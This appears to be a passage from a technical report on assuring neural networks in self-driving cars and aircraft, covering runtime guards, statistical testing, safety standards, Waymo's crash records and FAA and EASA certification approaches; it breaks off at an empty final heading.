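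Pedestrians don't broadcast their positions, so a guard that protects them needs learned perception, as Bloomfield and Rushby concede. The main objection to their approach is that the guard then has the same weakness as the component it guards.

Engineers can build a conventional guard for a car's actions. The guard takes the car's picture of its surroundings, simulates the planned manoeuvre and blocks it if it would cause a collision. Engineers can assure this calculation to a high standard, which makes it easy to overlook that the guard depends on the car's perception. If the car's perception has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian will also be missing from the guard's simulation, and the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits them.

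Engineers can instead give the guard a simple sensor. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think strong assurance is feasible for radar-based automatic emergency braking within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. However, such a guard can brake for no good reason, brake too hard, or cause a rear-end collision. It also covers only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

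Sometimes engineers can check learned perception against known facts. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, do this for a network that locates the corners of a runway in an image. Their method has four steps:

1. The network estimates each corner's position and how uncertain it is.
2. A conventional program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, given the runway's known dimensions.
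3. The program calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
4. If they differ too much from the network's estimates, allowing for the uncertainty, the system rejects the result.

This check is adapted from a method that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. It catches a runway corner that is badly inconsistent with the others, even if the network is confident about it. But four corners provide only eight coordinates, and solving for the aircraft's position and orientation takes six, which leaves only two for checking. If the network shifts all four corners as though the aircraft were 20 metres further left, they still form a plausible runway and the check passes.

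*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes also checking the network's internal features and discarding a result if the network has found too few that are relevant to the task. This could catch some mistakes that are consistent with the geometry, but the guard would again depend on the network. Neither check would transfer easily to pedestrians, who have no fixed shape or surveyed position.

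### Diverse perception, layers and narrow domains

Bloomfield and Rushby propose three remedies. The first gives the guard its own perception, with different sensors or a network of a different design. The guard's task can also be easier. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict what each will do, whereas the guard can treat both as obstacles and keep the car well away from them. This probably reduces shared failures, but nobody can say by how much.

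Readings from different sensors also have to be reconciled. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking with a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it never correctly predicted her path because it kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other", back to vehicle, and later to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the car's method of combining sensors was particularly poor and that better ones now exist, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

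Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a car could instead predict what its sensors will show next and pay special attention when the prediction is wrong. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly vanished from view, the car could infer that a white truck, hard to see against the clouds, might be blocking it, and change lanes as a precaution. This would make better use of the car's accumulated information, but they expect its learned parts to have only weak assurance.

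The second remedy is to add layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant leaves its normal range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts only when both have failed. In a car, a learned safety system could sit between the main system and the emergency brake. If the main system got into trouble every 100 hours and the middle layer resolved 99% of those cases, the emergency brake would have to act only once in 10,000 hours, which passengers might tolerate. Engineers could check a claim this modest by testing. The extra layer is a good answer to the complaint that simple guards are too disruptive, but it doesn't help with accidents that the last layer can't prevent, such as a sideways collision at a junction, because the assurance still comes from the emergency brake.

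The third remedy is to give each simple guard a very narrow operating domain and switch between guards as the domain changes. One might use radar and hard braking in slow traffic, while another looks further ahead on highways and reduces speed gently. Each guard has an easier job and should cause fewer false alarms. However, something has to recognise which domain the car is in, and a mistake would turn on the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the domain is simple enough to assure, although it may require learning. That seems reasonable for telling a highway from a traffic jam, but less so for recognising a city street where children may run out from between parked cars.

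The table shows how they rate the main combinations.

| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| A conventional guard checks actions against the car's own learned picture of the road | Not assurable |
| The guard has a separate learned picture, with no comparison between the two | Not assurable |
| Several different perception systems contribute to one shared picture | Weakly assurable |
| Any of these with a conventional emergency backup | Assurable, if the backup covers the hazards |

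The condition in the last row matters most. In ASTM's terms, a car may drive only where a monitor can detect each danger and a recovery function can handle it. For a drone in reserved airspace, the monitor and recovery function can cover the whole flight. For a car in a city, simple sensors and emergency braking leave large gaps in coverage, and the available ways to fill them depend on learned perception.

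### How much credit a guard should earn

Engineers and regulators disagree about how much evidence the network itself needs, even when the guard is excellent. Suppose leaving the runway counts as a hazardous failure, so the steering function needs Level B. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that under F3269 the guard's components must then meet Level B, while the network can remain unassured. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise accept assurance based on the architecture when the guard is conventional and strong enough.

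EASA is stricter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not reduce a learned component's assurance level merely because the component sits inside a larger system. The component must meet all the requirements of its assigned level, and at first EASA will not accept learned components at Levels A or B, so a taxiing network assigned Level B could not be approved even with a good guard. EASA is exploring runtime monitors as one way to show compliance, but they would supplement the evidence about the network, not replace it. The FAA treated Collins's cruise-altitude network similarly, although that network was only Level D, which left little room for a reduction.

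The disagreement also affects updates. One attraction of F3269 is that developers can improve the complex function after approval without repeating most of the certification, because the approved guard stays the same. If the network needs its own assurance, developers have to reassess its safety each time they retrain it.

EASA's caution makes sense for guards that use learned perception, since nobody can show that such guards fail independently of the network. It is harder to justify for a drone in reserved airspace with a conventional navigation system that can override the network. If that system guards against every hazard, more evidence about the network would add little to safety.

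But the network's quality still matters if the guard occasionally misses a failure. The guard that misses one failure in 10,000 achieves one accident in 10 million hours only if the network fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. If the network failed every hour, the same guard would allow an accident every 10,000 hours, even if the two failed independently. An applicant who wants credit for such a guard should therefore have to show how often the network will fail. Testing can support a figure like one failure in 1,000 hours, so this would require much less evidence than Level B assurance of the network.

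## Statistical evidence and the case of self-driving cars

Engineers need about 3,000 hours of failure-free testing to show that a network fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. If testing could also show that failures are much rarer than that, engineers wouldn't need to know how the network works. Self-driving cars are the best test of this idea, because one driverless fleet has now driven enough miles to compare its safety record with that of human drivers.

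### How much testing a failure rate needs

If a system has a chance *p* of failing in any hour, it gets through *n* hours without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers who want 95% confidence look for the *n* at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p), or about 3 / p
```

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what the 95% means. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a test this long would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system meets the bound.

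Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that lifetime at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of one failure per billion hours. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, and showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit would take three times as long.

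The official US rate in 2024 was 1.19 road deaths per 100 million miles, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Car engineers may also set their own targets. A driver-assistance architect interviewed by Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* aims for one failure in 100 million hours.

| Claim to support | Testing needed without a failure |
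|---|---|
| A network under a guard fails at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours, or about four months |
| A car kills no more people per mile than human drivers do | 252 million miles |
| A driver-assistance system fails at most once in 100 million hours | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |
| An airliner function fails at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need to test self-driving cars over hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they are safe. Small improvements over human drivers take the most miles to demonstrate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 11 years to cover 252 million miles.

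*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* replies that developers only have to show that a car is unlikely to be much worse than a human. This takes far less driving, since 25 million miles without a death would rule out a death rate ten times the human one. The article compares new self-driving cars to teenagers, who get a licence after a very basic test. But examiners can presume from experience that a teenager will drive much like other teenagers, and they have no such experience with a new network.

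The public may also want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there are involved in about 3,200. They conclude that a realistic target could be for the cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which is close to the target for airliners.

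Even modest targets require careful testing. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers have to draw their tests at random from the conditions the system will meet, in the same proportions, and need a reliable way to tell whether it passed each one. Testers also have to assume that the future will be like the past.

### Why confidence in the design reduces the testing

All these figures assume that engineers know nothing about a system except its test results. A method called conservative Bayesian inference also takes account of what they knew beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that *n* failure-free hours can support a forecast of 10*n* more comes from this method.

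In ordinary Bayesian inference, engineers assign a probability to every possible failure rate and update these probabilities as results come in. They can rarely justify so much detail, and may be able to defend only one statement, such as "we are 95% confident that this system has no faults". Infinitely many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

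Let *S* be the chance that a faulty version of the system would have survived the *n* hours of testing. If the real system did survive them, its chance of running another 10*n* hours without a failure is:

```
(0.95 + 0.05 * S^11) / (0.95 + 0.05 * S)
```

The engineers don't know *S*. If it is close to 0, the faults are so severe that testing would almost certainly have exposed them. If it is close to 1, the faults are so mild that they probably won't matter in the next 10*n* hours either. The worst case is an *S* of about 0.78, which still gives a 96% chance of success. Without the prior confidence, the reasoning that gives even odds for another *n* hours would give only about a 9% chance of success for another 10*n* hours.

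However, the engineers were at least 95% sure of success before they ran any tests, so the tests added only about one percentage point to their confidence. Almost all of it came from whatever justified the original 95%.

The same method applies to deaths per mile. Suppose a car maker already has some confidence that its car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and wants 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. The table shows how many miles the car must drive without a death.

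| Prior confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 275 million |
| 80% | 145 million |
| 90% | 70 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

Reducing the original 252 million miles by a factor of ten therefore requires a prior confidence of almost 94%. At 50%, the conservative method requires more miles than the simple formula. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method could make road testing feasible for developers who already have relatively high confidence.

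This is the best statistical argument for the established principles, since engineers get their prior confidence from checking requirements, reading code and measuring coverage. Experience also supports it, as Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. However, Bloomfield and Rushby class the crashes linked to MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system, as failures in how working parts interacted. The record therefore supports confidence that the code meets its requirements more than confidence that the requirements are right.

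Mathematically, prior confidence can come from something other than understanding the design. If a developer had correctly predicted the failure rate of each of ten released versions of a network, it could fairly claim some confidence in the eleventh. Few learned systems have a record like that, so a developer who claims 94% confidence in a new network usually has little to support it.

### Building confidence from accumulated miles

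Engineers can spread the testing over a system's working life, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. In the first year, only a few copies are in service, so engineers may need confidence for only 100,000 hours of operation. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. If the first year passes without a failure, the hours from that year support a forecast for the larger fleet in the second year, and the process repeats in later years.

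Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, rejects schemes that rely on miles driven alone. His talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) argued that such schemes won't work as developers hope, and that testing without a driver is itself unsafe. The public bears the risk while the developer is still collecting evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman added that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

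Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping that starts from justified prior confidence, as theirs does. They agree that early users face more risk than later ones, though they consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the first day. This is a good answer for conventional software, but it depends on justified prior confidence, which learned systems lack.

The simple formula also treats each mile as an independent test, although a thousand miles on the same dry road may be little more informative than a hundred. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to results that may depend on one another. It finds that confidence can eventually approach certainty when some tests fail, but stays lower when every test succeeds. A plausible reason is that an unbroken run of successes may only show that the tests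 were all alike. Several failures in a row also require more testing than the same number spread out.

### Certificates based on sampling

Computers can run tests much faster than cars can drive miles. Levy and Perl propose a certificate based on this, in two stages. First, a regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Then a statistical tool estimates the failure probability of the finished network without looking inside it:

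1. The tool takes an input that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, and rescales them if they don't.
4. It uses the curve to estimate how often a random alteration would cause a mistake.
5. It repeats this for a random set of inputs in the same category, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

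On the small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. Levy and Perl also applied the method to an automatic braking system to show that it can handle larger networks.

Separating the regulator's decision about acceptable risk from the measurement is a good idea, and the EU's AI Act doesn't set a number for acceptable risk. But the method can't support claims of very low failure rates. Its margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 18,000 sampled inputs for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about 2 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion. The fourth step avoids some of this sampling by assuming a bell curve, but rare failures lie at the far end of the curve, where there are few samples to show whether it fits. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't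 hold for every kind of input.

The certificate, like the solvers' proofs about photographs, covers only small changes to the sampled inputs. A pedestrian detector could therefore be certified and still miss wheelchair users if none of the sampled pictures showed any.

### How car standards and regulators adapted

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a program that departs from its design. But a network can miss a pedestrian even when the camera, the chip and the code all work as intended. The industry left ISO 26262 in place and added other documents to cover this problem. The table shows how each document applies to a car that hits someone in a wheelchair.

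| Document | What it addresses | A possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Parts that malfunction | A loose cable had cut off the camera |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A system that works as designed, but not well enough | The network doesn't recognise wheelchairs in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | The data, training and testing of AI in road vehicles | The training data contained almost no wheelchairs |
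| UL 4600 (2020) | The safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | Nobody had argued that the tests covered wheelchair users |

ISO 21448 asks engineers to classify driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Engineers address the dangerous situations they know about and search for others through simulation and road testing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such experiments as often massive but still incomplete.

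UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, requires the developer to present a safety case that covers a long list of topics. It prescribes no particular technology and sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Koopman (2024) defines a system as acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. On this view, a low crash rate is one piece of evidence among many.

National rules differ more than the standards do. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal equipment standards, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software first. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless services. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

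Many other countries approve vehicle types in advance under shared UN rules. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a much broader draft on automated driving and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote in June. If the forum adopts the draft, approvals under it could begin in early 2027 on the usual timetable. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, a safety case, and tests on tracks and roads, and would have to report problems in service.

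Some countries have introduced their own laws. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, and China approved its first two models with conditional automation in December 2025. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and the government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. These approaches all adapt the old principles to some extent, because none requires engineers to trace a network's behaviour to its parameters.

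### Why "pedestrian" resists full specification

An engineer might define a pedestrian as a person on foot, then add people in wheelchairs and children on scooters. The definition still leaves open what to do about a worker whose head and shoulders stick out of a manhole, someone climbing out of a parked car, or a person hidden behind the mattress they are carrying. A life-sized photograph on the side of a bus looks like a pedestrian but isn't one. People settle such cases easily without a rule that covers them all, and developers use this ability by labelling examples.

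Even a perfect definition in words would not enable a computer to identify the images that match it. The wording also depends on what the car needs to do. A guard can treat a person as another obstacle, but a program that predicts whether someone will step off the pavement needs much more information, such as whether they are looking at their phone or holding a child's hand. So ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 rely on measured performance over a range of situations, and engineers have to argue that the range is wide enough.

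### Separate modules or one network

Developers disagree about how much of the driving a single network should do. In a modular car, one program finds the objects around the car, another predicts their movements, a third plans a path and a fourth steers. Engineers can test each module separately and trace many mistakes to one of them. In an end-to-end system, training jointly adjusts everything between the cameras and the steering. This avoids losing information between modules. For example, a perception module that reports only "pedestrian, 20 metres" leaves out the pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, which would have helped the planner.

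Modular systems also make it easier to apply explicit driving rules. In 2017, researchers at the Israeli company Mobileye proposed a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a minimum following distance. In a simplified version for two cars at the same speed *v*, where the rear driver takes *t* seconds to react, the rule is:

```
gap = v*t + v^2 / (2*rear_braking) - v^2 / (2*front_braking)
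```

If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the rear car takes one second to react and then brakes gently at 4 metres per second squared while the front car brakes hard at 8, the gap between them must be at least 45 metres. Engineers can trace, test and prove a rule like this with established methods. But like the guards that rely on the car's own perception of the road, the rule protects only road users that the car has detected.

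Mobileye still favours separate subsystems and explicit rules. Tesla and the British company Wayve favour end-to-end learning. In 2024, Tesla said one network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of its hand-written code for city driving. Others combine the two. In late 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described a large model that it trains end to end but that also produces a readable list of objects and roads, so that a separate program can check the planned path. Nvidia pairs an end-to-end network with a conventional safety system.

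The most detailed crash data come from Waymo, whose cars rely on sensors, maps, checks and remote human assistants as well as neural networks. The data therefore can't show how much of the safety benefit comes from the networks, or whether a purely end-to-end car would be as safe.

### The crash records of driverless cars

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. The table compares this result with two other studies. The intervals marked "about" are somewhat too narrow because they are based only on the crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

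| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's running total | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | −95% | about −85% to −99% |
| Waymo's running total | 271.3 million | Any injury | −82% | about −79% to −85% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious injury or death | −90% | −78% to −100% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
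| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | −68% | about −59% to −75% |

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all writing for Waymo, adjusts the human crash rate for the times and places in which the fleet drives. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are at least twice the average, and Waymo drives proportionately more at night and in dense areas. The adjustment raises the human benchmark by 41% to 71%.

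*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an independent check by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It uses crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report even minor scrapes involving driverless cars (an amendment relaxed this in 2025). People often don't report crashes to the police, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have done so. Only 22% of the reports met this standard, including 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The Waymo cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

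An independent analysis of Waymo's safety was overdue. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* argued that nobody yet knew the answer. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed, but quoted an expert who admitted that the evidence would be more credible if less of it came from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues did their own analysis, although they relied on Waymo for mileage data.

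The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo's advantage looks much larger in San Francisco, with a 90% reduction against 71% in Phoenix. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds the opposite order, with 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix. The two analyses count different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo's analysis gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Both find an improvement in each city, but none of the percentages is precise.

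Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not make this adjustment for serious injuries.

It is also unclear which human drivers self-driving cars should be compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or driving old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. According to Miller (2026), the group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars but significantly more serious or fatal ones. Miller rejects the claim. Waymo's whole record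 includes only three serious crashes, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to nearly three times that rate, and comparisons with an unusually safe group of drivers are still uncertain.

Koopman's worry about software updates applies here too, since Waymo pools the miles from every version. Reassuringly, the estimates have hardly changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% over 271.3 million. If updates had often made the cars much more dangerous, the average would probably have changed, but it could still hide a bad version that ran for only a week.

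Companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies, but that can't show whether any of them crashes less often. Waymo's results exclude freeways and come from cities with little snow.

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats less total harm as only the starting point. Koopman and Widen add other conditions, including that the cars must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently. Waymo's data are encouraging about the risk to vulnerable people. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. Crash rates are less useful for judging negligence. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because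 cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, which would be negligent for a human driver even if no child was hurt.

### What the records show about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If one of Waymo's three serious crashes had killed one person (an assumption for illustration), the 95% interval for its death rate would run from less than 0.01 to 1.7 times the national rate.

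The 252 million miles in the original calculation are enough only if nobody dies. Each death raises the number of miles needed for 95% confidence that the fleet's fatality rate is no higher than the national average.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 252 million |
| 1 | 399 million |
| 2 | 529 million |
| 3 | 652 million |

These totals are only a guide, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. A fair test would use the rate at which cars in the same cities are involved in fatal crashes, whoever is at fault.

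The large fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence of fewer deaths, since most things that prevent a serious crash also prevent a fatal one. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans had caused these crashes, so the simulation can't show whether the software would cause new kinds of fatal crashes. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian made a mistake that a human driver probably wouldn't have made, as Bloomberg notes. A faulty update could also affect every car in a fleet on the same day, and years of separate trips would give little warning of it.

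For ordinary crashes, however, direct evidence about deaths may be available soon. Two or fewer deaths in 529 million miles would be enough to show that Waymo's death rate was no worse than the national average. If its true rate were a fifth of that average, it would have about an 87% chance of meeting this threshold. The fleet added about 16 million miles a month between September 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would reach 529 million in late 2027, though by then its software will differ from the software that drove the first miles.

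## Does the answer depend on how severe a failure would be?

Testing alone can show that a system meets aviation's limit on the rate of minor failures, but it can't feasibly do this for catastrophic ones. Aviation regulators have settled on a compromise that fits this difference, in which they will consider a neural network where its failure would be minor but hold back where it could be catastrophic.

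### Why networks fit at Level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through DO-178C objective by objective. They counted 43 verification objectives and found that only nine apply at Level D. Developers must show, for example, that the high-level requirements are consistent, that the tests cover all of them, and that the program meets them in normal and abnormal conditions. The objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage start to apply at Level C.

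Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. Programmers then write ordinary code to carry out its arithmetic. Nobody can trace the weights to anything, but Level D does not require such tracing.

Cofer describes Level D software as a "black box" and notes that the standard has no requirements for unintended functions at this level. The developers of a Level D altitude alert would still have to test it below the selected altitude, but they could meet the standard without ever finding the landing-gear branch in the code. Networks therefore hardly need new principles at Level D, because the requirements they can't meet don't apply.

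### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace and the FAA tried this on Recommended Cruise Level, a compact network that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose it because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so little could go wrong. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function was not new, that the aim was to test the certification path, and that Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year.

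The FAA deals with novel designs through issue papers, in which it and an applicant record a problem and agree on how to resolve it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence that the company submitted:

- **Design and use.** Collins described the network's architecture, its purpose and its operational design domain.
- **Data and training.** It explained how it had collected and prepared the data, and which tools and settings it had used for training.
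- **Performance.** It supplied test results to show that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The third item is ordinary Level D evidence. The other two include information that a developer of conventional Level D software wouldn't need, such as the history of the training data. The FAA agreed in an approved issue paper that these kinds of evidence could show compliance. The agreement applies to several FAA technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

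An issue paper settles what an applicant has to show but does not approve the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues also give no accuracy figures or dataset sizes, so another company can learn from the case what kinds of evidence to bring, but not how much.

### Moving a runway-sign detector up a level

Academic researchers have tried to go further. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel imagined three uses for a network that finds airport signs in camera images.

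| Use | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew about signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if they don't react | C |
| Autonomy | Helps to steer an aircraft that taxis itself | B or A |

They built the first version and argued that it could meet every Level D objective. They used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30% of which they kept for testing, and about 50 real images, mostly from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network's average precision on the combined test images was over 99%, above the required 95%. But even if the network had made no mistakes on the real images, that would show with 95% confidence only that it errs on fewer than about 6% of such images. The researchers say they wanted to demonstrate the process and had not attempted full-scale testing.

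To reach Level C, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, made four additions:

1. A different person developed a second network, with a different design and in a different programming language.
2. The second network learned from images that came from a different flight simulator.
3. A monitor compares the two networks' answers. If they disagree about the type of sign, or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid.
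4. A software tool links each image to the data requirements it represents, such as an airport, a type of weather or a distance.

Each network stays at Level D, and the team claims Level C for the combination. Of the 23 further objectives they analysed, they say they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model instead of the final code, and justified five by the architecture. Their detailed table lists only four as justified by the architecture and leaves the fifth, on how parts of the code exchange data and control, outside the study. The four that rely on the architecture concern derived requirements, traceability and two kinds of test coverage. The team therefore uses the second network as a substitute for meeting principles that networks fail.

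The monitor is in one way a poor substitute for traceability and coverage, because they can expose unwanted behaviour before an aircraft flies, while the monitor can catch it only in operation and only when the networks disagree. The networks may well agree on a wrong answer where both sets of images have the same gap. The system is supposed to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the team's data requirements call for images taken 10 to 16 metres from a sign. Checking the images against those requirements would not reveal that longer distances are missing.

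The monitor also suits some uses better than others. If one network sees a "do not enter" sign and the other misses it, the monitor withholds the output and the aircraft doesn't brake. Marking the output as invalid is better than withholding it, but only if the crew take notice. The team set the overlap threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. If the monitor rejected one image in 20, a camera taking ten images a second would produce an invalid result about every two seconds while a sign was in view. Engineers would have to smooth out these invalid results, or pilots would soon ignore them.

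Whether the method scales to Levels A and B depends on how often the two networks fail together, as it does for a network and its guard. Suppose each network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. The table shows the largest share of their failures that the two networks can have in common, and how long engineers would have to test to show with 95% confidence that they stay within that limit.

| Target for the pair | Largest share of failures in common | Testing needed |
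|---|---|---|
| Major failures (Level C) | 1 in 100 | 300,000 hours |
| Hazardous failures (Level B) | 1 in 10,000 | 30 million hours |
| Catastrophic failures (Level A) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 billion hours |

Engineers would need the same number of hours if they tested the pair as a single system. A second network can make the system much safer, but it doesn't make a very low failure rate any easier to demonstrate by testing. At Levels A and B, engineers would need a further reason to believe that the networks fail independently.

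*DEM* (2024) notes that earlier work on certifying networks had discussed Levels D and C, but none had reached Level A. Paul and colleagues have since sketched an argument for a Level A runway system, but much of its evidence is still missing.

### Two regulatory strategies

EASA writes the framework first. It published a roadmap for AI in 2020 and a second in 2023, along with concept papers setting out what it expects from applicants. Developers with early projects can apply under special conditions based on those papers. But EASA will initially refuse any learned component that includes Level A or B items, however good the evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods, and say EASA will reconsider as methods improve.

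The FAA started later, in about 2022, and works from one application to the next. Its rule is to use existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expects its regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for frozen networks, because they require a system to do its job without unacceptable hazards, whatever the technology. It finds the more detailed software guidance inadequate, particularly on traceability. It also warns that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviours, which they must do before they can analyse their effects.

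The roadmap sets no formal limit at Level C, but it recommends starting with less critical functions and moving gradually to more critical ones. In July 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical networks might be possible in three to five years.

The FAA also considers the type of aircraft. It suggests that Level D may be enough for a drone function whose failure could cause a loss of control, because people accept more risk from a small drone than from an airliner. The same failure in an airliner could be catastrophic.

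EASA's strategy gives developers requirements before they start, but a framework written ahead of the projects can require things that nobody can deliver, such as useful generalisation bounds for large networks. The FAA's strategy keeps requirements close to real products, but each issue paper covers one project, so other companies have little guidance until the agency publishes something more general. It planned to do so from early 2026, in position papers on particular uses of AI. A company that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

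AIA, the trade association of the American aerospace industry, argues that learned systems should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk profile. It is reasonable to accept the same failure rate for both. But the same evidence may not be enough to show that a learned system meets that rate, because engineers can inspect conventional code for unwanted functions and can't yet do this for a large neural network.

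### The position in December 2026

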